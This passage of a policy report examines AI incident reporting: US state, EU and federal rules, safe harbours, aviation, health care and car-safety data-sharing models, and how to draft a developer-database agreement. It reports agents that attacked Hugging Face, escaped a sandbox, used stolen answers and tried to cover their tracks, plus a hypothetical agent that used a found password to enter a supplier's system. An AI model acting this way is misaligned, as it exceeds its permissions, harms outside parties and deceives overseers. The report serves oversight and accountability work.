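Arnold and Llerena explain that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

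The fourth category does not require harm, but all of its conditions must hold at once:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguable. On the first, the agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide this. On the second, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability but had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the third condition the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

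They wrote this in July on limited facts. Investigators later found that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026). This finding strengthens the argument for deception but gives less support to the third condition. State officials said that the attack did not meet the threshold, most likely because the law requires proof of catastrophic risk before it requires a report, even though the report might help to provide that proof.

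California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. A developer that sends the same summary to a database gives up that confidentiality, so its lawyers may prefer that it file only the report the law requires.

#### The European rules

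The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. One user's hospital stay could qualify as a serious incident if a chatbot's advice led to it, though it would probably fall outside California's definition.

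OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that the company did not notify them of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI partly blames uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers. It wants authorities to interpret the law according to its purpose and to give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

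#### Washington's changing position

No federal law required AI developers to report safety incidents as of November 2026, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. H.R. 9333, introduced in June, would define terms from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. Delo reports that an AI incident-reporting bill, apparently this one, has stalled. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits and would override some state law, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If it passed, a developer might face a different threshold from California's.

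The White House began its own process in October. The Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. The force has no regulatory powers. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, and Clayton has said it is considering mandatory reporting.

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An event that nearly became a control incident counts as a near miss. According to Hoefer, a company that follows the guidance would preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. It could then share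 information with the agencies through dedicated channels.

These practices could make a later agreement with a database easier, because the developer would already have organised records. They also require the documents that a plaintiff wants. After the Capital One ruling, a developer would struggle to argue that it wrote a routine after-action report because of litigation. Once the practices become common, a plaintiff may cite a developer's failure to follow them as evidence of carelessness.

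Prosecutors might want the records too. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that the task force will also develop guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Companies that report their own incidents could get credit under that guidance, but a developer can't count on that yet.

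#### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, proposed seven changes to reporting rules in September 2026:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish reliably whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
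6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring in most of the agent incidents of that summer. The fourth would help an AIID editor who knows that an agent broke into a company but not who built the agent. None of the seven, as GovAI summarises them, gives a public database a right to the reports. The last comes closest, but the industry could share its lessons through a closed exchange instead.

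Mandatory reporting would reduce one of the risks of sharing. If every developer had to report near misses, a candid company would stand out less, and its lawyers would have less reason to fear being the first to disclose. The effect would be smaller if the reports stayed confidential, because the public would still see reports only from companies that chose to publish them.

### Safe harbours and the cyber-sharing law

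A safe harbour for incident reports would limit how others could use a report against the company that made it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for looking for problems. Trout and colleagues want a voluntary, anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. None of these proposals protects developers yet, and the SAFE draft has no formal safe harbour.

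Immunity for any incident that a company reports would leave injured users, such as the man with the heart condition, without a remedy. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court while still letting him obtain the logs and question the engineers, much as some protections in aviation and health care do. This would reduce the company's legal risk in writing a candid account, though publication could still alert him to a claim.

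In November 2026 the White House task force moved towards some form of legal relief, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. The administration's statement, as reported by CNA, mentions critical infrastructure providers, which fits Geller's version better. Under that version, Hugging Face might benefit but OpenAI would not. Either way, a federal agency's decision not to enforce its rules does not prevent a private person or a state from suing.

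The closest existing legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government or with each other. Indicators include security vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them, and other signs of an attack. The Act limits lawsuits over the sharing itself and includes an antitrust exemption. Giving indicators to the federal government does not waive privilege, but the Act has no such provision for giving them to a private body such as the AIID. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

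As of mid-November, the Act was due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acted. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

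Even if Congress renews it, the Act covers only some AI incidents. Under October's federal guidance, a cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system or its information is the target, while a control incident is one in which the AI is the source. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the two can overlap. When OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox, the flaw and the method of attack were probably cyber threat indicators, but an account of how training had made the agents likely to do this probably would not be.

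The visa applications are a harder case, because the model used a public form and the State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems. The Act could give a developer some protection when it tells a database how an agent broke into a server, but it doesn't cover an explanation of why a chatbot told a man to stop taking his medication.

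## What aviation, health care and car safety have arranged

In the United States, pilots, hospitals and carmakers also hold evidence that a regulator or a plaintiff could use against them, and each group gives some of it to an outside body that cannot punish them. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, hospitals send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and carmakers give vehicle records to MITRE, the non-profit that also runs an exchange for AI incidents. In return, pilots can avoid some penalties and hospitals can keep their analyses out of court, while carmakers rely mainly on a contract for protection.

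### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

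The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Many in aviation still did not trust an enforcement agency with the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement powers, to take over as a third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

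The FAA helps to fund ASRS, so the system relies on separate staff for its independence from the regulator. According to NASA ASRS, its analysts and managers, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may not hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

#### What a pilot gets for reporting

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it may still receive a formal finding of violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

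1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot lacks the competence or qualifications to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still investigate if it learns of the violation from another source, but it can't use the NASA report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action.

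Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA forwards them with the names attached, sending crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The FAA receives both. Applied to AI, this exception would exclude much of what an incident database records. In US aviation, an event counts as an accident if someone is seriously injured, and a hospital stay of more than 48 hours is enough. Under that rule, the case of the man who spent four days in hospital after following a chatbot's advice would have counted as an accident, and whoever reported it would have had no waiver.

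#### How NASA hides identities

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The reporter's name and contact details appear only on a strip at the top of the form, and an analyst may use them to telephone with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as the proof that the waiver requires. It keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

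The published records leave out company names and exact times, but readers can still learn what happened and why. One example in NASA ASRS's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) gives the date only as October 2025, the time as afternoon and the airport as "ZZZ", and does not identify the pilot or the city. A hobbyist had flown a drone over a restricted area, and three police officers came to the balcony to ask for its return. The pilot explained that the app for checking airspace had closed down and its link to the FAA's website had failed. The chart the pilot used instead did not mark the restricted area.

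Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and research studies, and sends alerts to organisations that can fix a hazard.

#### Volume and results

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years. In June 2026 it received 11,992 and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). That was more reports in one month than the AIID had collected since its launch, and they came from people who work in aviation rather than from the press.

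Some alerts lead directly to fixes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots found hard to read in bad weather. After another, an FAA office began correcting a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

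ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything. Its August 2026 newsletter includes a report from a controller who was "absolutely begging" for a review of one approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey. Controllers had complained for years about the approach, where small aircraft cross the path of descending jets.

Nobody can calculate the rate of accidents or near misses from the reports, either. NASA receives several thousand reports of altitude errors a year and says that these could be more than half of all such errors or only a small fraction. The number of reports gives only a minimum for the number of errors, and it can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Total reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, most likely because the pandemic had grounded so many flights.

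Reporting can be much more complete for events that are easy to recognise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, but a user who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never realise that the advice was wrong.

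### ASIAS and the airlines' own data

Pilots can report only what they notice, but airlines also have recordings from their aircraft and reports from their internal safety programmes. Since 2007 they have shared some of this through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA funds and MITRE operates.

ASIAS began with seven airlines that signed memoranda of understanding, according to its *About* page. MITRE now counts 46, which account for more than 99% of US airline operations. It combines their data with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. ASIAS says that MITRE holds the airlines' data in de-identified form and that the members and the FAA see pooled results. Operators are willing to join partly because they trust MITRE as a third party, according to the trade magazine Business Aviation Insider.

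A 2012 federal law stops the FAA from releasing safety information that airlines submit voluntarily under such programmes in response to public records requests. Protection from disclosure in lawsuits is less certain. In 1997 a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for pilots' reports to an airline's internal programme, but in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise one in a case over a crash at Lexington. An AI developer that copied only aviation's arrangements would therefore still face the risk that most worries its lawyers, which is having to disclose its reports in a lawsuit.

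ASIAS claims to have completed more than 150 studies, which led to 24 safety measures that the industry adopted voluntarily and three formal safety alerts. One recent study covered circle-to-land approaches, in which a pilot lines up with one runway using instruments and then circles by eye to land on another. The business aviation association NBAA (2026) reported that ten accidents during these approaches killed 17 people between 2008 and 2023. The resulting leaflet for pilots, ASIAS's *Circle-to-Land Approach Hazards* (2026), lists problems that appear in voluntary reports, such as unstable approaches and high workload, without identifying the operators that supplied the reports.

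Having good safety data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that existing safety data showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. The FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted on it in time. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02* (2026) also criticised the FAA and the army for not sharing data proactively. An agreement on AI incidents could fail in the same way if it requires a developer to send data but makes nobody responsible for studying it.

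### Patient safety organisations

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Hospitals were reluctant to analyse errors in writing because patients' lawyers could obtain the analysis. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

The Act created patient safety organisations (PSOs), which collect reports of errors from hospitals and other health care providers and advise them on prevention. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality keeps the official list of PSOs. To stay on it, a PSO must have contracts with more than one provider. Health insurers cannot become PSOs, and the government does not pay for the service.

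#### The contract and the privilege

A hospital first signs a contract with a Patient Safety Organization (PSO). It then sets up an internal process, called a patient safety evaluation system, for gathering and analysing material to send. The PSO examines the hospital's cases alongside those from other providers and sends back advice.

The law protects "patient safety work product", which includes analyses that a hospital prepares for the PSO and sends to it, the PSO's own analyses, and the deliberations inside the hospital's evaluation system. A patient's lawyer cannot normally obtain this material or use it in court, and anyone who discloses it improperly may have to pay a penalty. Sending the material to the PSO does not waive the privilege, whereas an AI developer that gives a lawyer's memo to an incident database has no assurance that the memo will stay privileged.

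The privilege does not cover original documents, such as medical records and bills, or material that the hospital collects separately for another purpose. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyers can still get the chart and question the nurse, but they cannot get the analysis the hospital prepared for the PSO on why two drug labels looked alike.

A similar law for AI could protect the engineers' written analysis of the medication case if they had prepared it for the database. The man would lose the most useful document in his lawsuit, but the engineers would have less reason to avoid writing it.

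#### How courts have narrowed it

Hospitals often have to report the same errors to their state government. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that a hospital could not claim the federal privilege for an incident report that state law required it to create. The court softened its approach in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). It held that a hospital could protect other material in its evaluation system if it had met its state reporting duties, although a judge could inspect disputed documents in private.

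Florida's supreme court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). The court relied partly on the state constitution, which gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. The federal health department had advised in 2016 that records made to satisfy an outside obligation are not protected work product. But in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), an Illinois appeals court let a hospital use the privilege to withhold incident reports it had collected for its PSO.

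These cases matter for AI because reporting laws are multiplying. If a state required developers to write a detailed account of an incident, a court could find that no privilege covers that account, even if the developer also sent it to a database. Unless Congress settles this in the statute, each new reporting duty could reduce what a developer can share in confidence.

#### What the public sees

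PSOs issue general warnings and advice, and they may pass data to a national network of databases once it no longer identifies patients or providers. The network uses standard forms, called Common Formats, so that a report of a fall in one hospital can be compared with a report from another. The network first published data in 2019, 14 years after the Act.

That year the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Of those, 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent future errors. The second figure reflects the opinion of hospitals that had chosen to take part, and it doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm. Many hospitals thought PSOs duplicated other safety work, and some were unsure how far the legal protection extended.

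### Carmakers' data on driver assistance

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018 as a voluntary arrangement between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), their regulator. MITRE again acts as the trusted third party.

Each carmaker gives MITRE the identification numbers of its vehicles and the safety features fitted to each. State governments supply police records of crashes. MITRE matches the two, so it knows, for example, which crashed cars had automatic braking. The carmakers and NHTSA see the combined results, but no carmaker sees a competitor's data.

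Contracts provide the main protection. PARTS offers no immunity from lawsuits or penalties, and carmakers must still report safety defects to NHTSA. But they risk less by sharing data than a hospital does, because listing which cars have automatic braking is not an admission of fault.

PARTS published its first large study in November 2022. Eight carmakers supplied data on 47 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2020, and 13 states supplied crash records. The main findings were:

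| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking with a collision warning | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49% |
| The same, counting only crashes with injuries | Hitting the vehicle in front | 53% |
| Collision warning alone | Hitting the vehicle in front | 16% |
| Lane-departure warning with lane-keeping assistance | One vehicle leaving the road | 8% |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | No statistically significant effect |

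The last row is a good sign for PARTS's credibility, because the carmakers were selling that feature.

The researchers allowed for how much people drove by using crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a baseline, since automatic braking does little to prevent those. Suppose cars without the feature hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with the feature do so only 51 times per 100, it has cut such crashes by about 49%. The study also adjusted for other differences between the crashes.

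An AI developer could use the same method to test a safeguard without revealing how many people use its chatbot. Before and after introducing the safeguard, it would compare the number of harmful medical answers with the number of errors of a type the safeguard should not affect. The comparison would work only if the developer were equally likely to detect both types of error.

A second PARTS study, in January 2025, covered 98 million vehicles. It found that automatic braking prevented 46% of crashes into the vehicle in front for model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% for model years 2021 to 2023.

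### Would these arrangements work for AI?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes ASRS as the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a non-regulatory body. It also finds that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because fear of punishment discourages candid reports. The AIID names developers so that the public can see which systems were involved in harm, while NASA removes company names from ASRS reports so that people will explain what went wrong. To serve both purposes, a database would probably need to keep confidential reports separate from its public records.

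#### Anonymity and the number of developers

Removing names can protect the identity of a pilot among thousands in NASA's records, or of an airline among 46 in ASIAS. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name protects it much less, especially if a record describes a recognisable product or an event already in the news.

Eight carmakers were enough for PARTS because it published combined estimates and no accounts of individual crashes. A third party could do the same for AI by reporting, for instance, how often agents had tried to leave their test environments across all participating companies. Developers could accept that more easily than a set of anonymous case histories. They would still have to trust the third party with the raw data, and if one company had most of the cases, readers could easily guess which one.

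#### What counts as an incident

A pilot told to fly at 10,000 feet who climbs to 10,500 has plainly made an altitude error, but AI has few limits that clear. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain, and it describes even the purpose of reporting as unsettled. An investigator who wants to reproduce the event may need the agent's memory, tools, permissions and messages. A court may need proof that nobody altered the logs. Someone counting incidents needs little more than a date and a category.

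Health care's Common Formats show how slowly agreement can come when a system tries to cover every kind of harm. An AI arrangement could start with a single kind that both sides can recognise, such as an agent entering a computer system without authorisation. Harmful medical advice would be a poor first choice because doctors may disagree about whether an answer was wrong and whether it caused the injury.

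#### Who could offer protection

The FAA's promise is valuable because the FAA could otherwise suspend a pilot's licence. No US federal agency licenses frontier developers. The European Commission can fine them, and California's attorney general can ask a court to do so. Either could in principle offer leniency for early reports, but neither appears to have offered anything like the FAA's waiver.

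The FAA's waiver also protects individuals. An AI engineer has no licence to lose but may fear being fired, which no regulator's waiver would prevent. The 2005 health care law forbids a provider to retaliate against staff who report to a PSO. A system that took reports from AI engineers would need a similar rule.

For the companies themselves, the health care model fits better, since they mainly fear lawsuits. But only legislation can create that privilege.

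NASA's role would be easier to fill, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology already works on AI and does not regulate developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says that a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that make its own oversight look poor. A separate body has less reason to worry about that.

#### Products that keep changing

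The cars in the 2022 PARTS study were between about two and seven years old, and most were still on the road. A developer might replace a chatbot's model several times before a similar study of it appeared. AI agents change even faster because they choose tools and data as they work. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

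NASA's alerts are a better model for urgent faults, because analysts can issue one without waiting for enough cases to support a statistical study. NASA's incident narratives can stay useful longer than a measured failure rate. An account of how an agent escaped through a badly configured network tool could still help another developer after the model behind that agent has gone out of service.

Speed also matters for preserving evidence. The EU AI Act sets six months as the minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk AI systems, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that some attacks may take longer than that to discover. An editor who asks about an old incident may find that the developer has deleted the relevant logs.

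#### The closest match for an incident database

In PARTS, outsiders supply records of events and the companies supply technical details that outsiders can't see, an arrangement that would also suit the AIID. The AIID could give a third party a list of incidents with dates and product names. Developers would add the model version and the safeguards in force, and the third party would publish only combined findings.

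The list of incidents would be the weak part, because the AIID depends mostly on the news, whereas PARTS has police records, which officers make whether or not a journalist covers the crash. The combined findings could show which model versions and safeguards recur in publicly known incidents, but not whether such incidents were becoming rarer.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites the National Performance of Dams Program, whose directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. An independent AI incident database could strengthen its collection in the same way if hospitals, poison centres and police forces recorded when a chatbot figured in a case and shared those records. The database would then include incidents that neither the press nor developers had selected.

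## Drafting the agreement

Airlines sign a memorandum to join ASIAS, and hospitals sign a contract with a patient safety organisation. There appears to be no published model for an agreement between an incident database and a frontier developer, so they would have to borrow mostly from METR and the members' exchanges. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026, so anyone who copies terms from its spring pilot should check for newer ones.

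The two sides could also start without a contract. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary exchanges between developers and governments that can be informal, ongoing and "shaped by mutual agreement". An informal arrangement is quicker to set up, but either side can reinterpret it once an incident becomes embarrassing. A database that wants a written agreement needs its own lawyer, as METR had when Neal & Leroy advised it on the pilot.

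Suppose a developer, Company A, sells an AI agent that does bookkeeping for small firms. On 3 March 2027, a building firm tells the agent to chase an overdue refund. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's accounts system and copies a list of 212 customers. Company A's monitor flags this 40 minutes later, and the company's staff confirm it on 5 March.

### Purpose and permitted use

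A broad purpose such as "improving AI safety" is easy to agree on, but the two sides will probably interpret it differently later. A list of permitted uses takes longer to negotiate but shows the developer's lawyers where the limits are. The list could allow the database to complete and correct its records, publish entries and combined statistics, and warn other developers that have signed the same terms. The database must make sure the list includes publication, because the Forum's nine permitted uses leave it out.

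A precise list may also help with competition law. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the antitrust exemption in the US cyber-sharing law covers only information that companies exchange for the law's stated purposes. The paper proposes a similar exemption for AI safety, which would presumably also depend on why the companies share information.

The agreement should also limit what the developer can do. The developer should use the editors' drafts to investigate incidents, not to put pressure on the people who complained. Its sales staff should not be allowed to cite the agreement as evidence that its products are safe.

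### Which events, and by when

An agreement can let the developer choose which incidents to share. The developer's lawyers will be comfortable with this, but the developer can send the mild incidents and withhold the rest. If the database instead asks about cases it already knows of, the arrangement takes few resources to run but never brings in incidents the public has not heard of. The database can learn of new cases if the agreement lists categories of event that the developer must report.

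The agreement could sensibly start with one mandatory category, unauthorised access to a computer system by an agent, and a right to ask about any incident already in the database. Gekker and colleagues recommend also defining what is out of scope. For example, Company A might exclude attempts that fail inside a sandbox and send a monthly count of them instead.

An agreement that copied a legal reporting threshold would leave out too much. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, applies only when harm occurs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it excludes security weaknesses in agents unless they lead to such harm.

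Gekker and colleagues put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, while the Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Setting two deadlines would address both concerns. Within five business days of confirming the incident (by 12 March), Company A would send the date, the product, the type of event and whether anyone outside the company is still at risk. It would send the full record within 45 days (by 19 April).

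The Forum also warns about triggering a legal duty to report. To avoid this, the contract can state that a notice is not an admission that the event meets a legal threshold. That wording can't override the law, so Company A should check its legal duties before it sends anything.

If the deadline runs from confirmation, a developer gains time by confirming slowly. A final deadline of 15 business days after a person first reviews the alert would limit this. The editors should also note how they first heard of each incident, because a developer whose incidents regularly reach the newspapers before the database is not keeping to the agreement.

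### Record fields

For incidents involving agents, Pustozerova and colleagues would document the messages, the reasoning, the data the agent read or changed, and how much autonomy it had, both by design and in practice. They would also document which tools the agent could use, which it did use, and whose identity and permissions it had. Identity and permissions matter most in the bookkeeping case, because the agent entered the system with the supplier's password.

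An agreement can distinguish the evidence a company logs from the evidence it discloses. The company would preserve everything from the day of the first notice but send the database only a summary in agreed fields. The summary should leave out analysis by the company's lawyers, since sharing it could waive privilege.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend avoiding narrative text in standardised reports because categories protect confidentiality better. But NASA's reports are useful to other pilots because of their narratives. A database could ask for fixed fields and a short narrative, and show the narrative only to its own analysts.

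The agreement should require developers to mark each empty field "unknown", "withheld" or "not applicable". Otherwise an editor can't tell whether Company A failed to log the agent's permissions or refused to share them. If "withheld" becomes more common from one quarter to the next, the editors should ask why before they renew the agreement.

### User privacy

Company A can protect users best by sending no conversations, and for most records the fields are enough. When the exact words matter, such as when a chatbot gives medical advice, the company can ask the user for consent or send a paraphrase, because deleting names alone would not protect the user.

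Consent covers only the party that gives it. The building firm can consent to sharing its own instructions to the agent, but not on behalf of the supplier's 212 customers.

Before a record is shared beyond the analysts, someone who has not worked on it should spend an hour using a search engine to try to identify the people in it. If these attempts often succeed, the fields are too detailed.

### Who may see what

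The database could give all its staff access to the developer's confidential records, give copies to a few named analysts, or have the analysts read them on the developer's computers. Reading them there reduces the risk of a leak from the database, but the developer may then be able to see which records the analysts open and guess what they plan to publish. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully when the evaluators lack privacy. Giving copies to named analysts is better if the database can protect the copies. The contract should also deny the developer access to the editors' notes and sources.

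Within METR, only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

The contract should name the AI tools that analysts may use. If an analyst pastes Company A's record into a chatbot made by Company B, the record reaches a competitor's systems. Pustozerova and colleagues add that attackers could extract information by exploiting agents that write or analyse incident reports.

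The table shows the bookkeeping incident in three versions. "Members" are other developers that have signed the same terms.

| Field | Full record for named analysts | De-identified record for members | Public entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2027, with times | First quarter of 2027 | March 2027 |
| Developer and product | Company A, with the exact model version | Bookkeeping agent sold to small firms | Company A's bookkeeping agent |
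| User | A building firm, under a case number | A small firm | A small firm |
| Affected parties | The supplier, by name, and 212 customers | A supplier and 100 to 500 customers | A supplier and its customers |
| What the agent did | Each step, with its tool calls and excerpts of its reasoning | Used a password from an email to enter an outside system and copy data | The same, in plain language |
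| Safeguard | A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning flagged the access after 40 minutes | A monitor that reads reasoning flagged it within an hour | Company A says it detected the access that day |
| Similar cases | Six in 90 days, among 1.8 million tasks | Fewer than ten | Fewer than ten, according to Company A |
| Cause | Engineers' findings, with their level of confidence | The agent treated a password it found as permission to use it | Company A's explanation, attributed to it |
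| Repair | The change and its date | A test that other developers can run | Company A says it has changed the agent |

The AIID works from public sources, so the agreement should require Company A to publish a short statement that the editors can cite. The public description might read: "Company A's bookkeeping agent reportedly used a password from an old email to enter a supplier's accounts system and copy customer records." If software wrote the summary, the entry should label it as software-written, as the OECD's entries do.

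Any member could match this entry to the de-identified record and learn that Company A's monitor reads its agents' reasoning. De-identification therefore no longer protects Company A, though it still protects the building firm and the supplier. Company A should put in the members' record only what it would be willing to tell competitors under its own name.

### Why anonymity fails in a small group

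If the monitor had stopped the agent before it logged in, the database would probably not publish an entry for the near miss, and Company A might expect the members' record to conceal its identity.

Suppose four developers take part. Only A and B sell bookkeeping agents to small firms, and only A and C have monitors that read an agent's reasoning, so the two details together identify A. If each detail halves the number of candidates, *k* details leave about *n*/2ᵏ of *n* companies. Two details narrow four developers to one, but they narrow the 46 airlines in ASIAS only to 11 or 12.

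Totals can also reveal a single company's count. Suppose three developers report 37 incidents in one quarter, then a fourth joins and the total rises to 52. If the first three developers' counts stayed the same, the newcomer reported 15 incidents (52 − 37). An outsider may not know whether those counts changed, but if their combined count moved by no more than three, the newcomer reported between 12 and 18. If only two companies report, each can learn the other's count by subtracting its own from the total.

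| Remedy | What it would do here | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser fields | "Office agent" and "automated monitor" could fit all four developers. Rounding the totals to 40 and 50 would put the newcomer's count anywhere from 1 to 19 | Members can't tell whether their own product has the same weakness |
| Delay | Makes the information less useful to competitors, but they can still do the subtraction | Warnings may come too late |
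| Minimum group size | Hides categories that only one or two companies report. A minimum of three would not stop the subtraction, because both totals pass | New and rare failures disappear from the statistics |
| Added noise | Can hide whether one incident is in the total | Hiding a whole company's count makes a small total useless |

Adding noise means changing each total by a random amount before publication. Under differential privacy, the usual mathematical method, the typical size of the change depends on how much one contributor can affect the total, divided by a privacy setting called epsilon. With epsilon at 1, a common way of hiding a single incident adds noise with a standard deviation (a typical error) of about 1.4. Someone who subtracted one total from the other would still get 15, give or take about 2. If each company could report up to 20 incidents, hiding a company's whole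 count would take a standard deviation of about 28, and readers could then learn very little from a total of 52.

A member could also get around a minimum based on the number of reports. If the database publishes a category once it has ten reports, a member could file nine false ones, and publication would then reveal that someone else had reported a real case. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that competitors could combine crafted reports with published totals in this way. A minimum based on the number of companies reporting is harder to manipulate.

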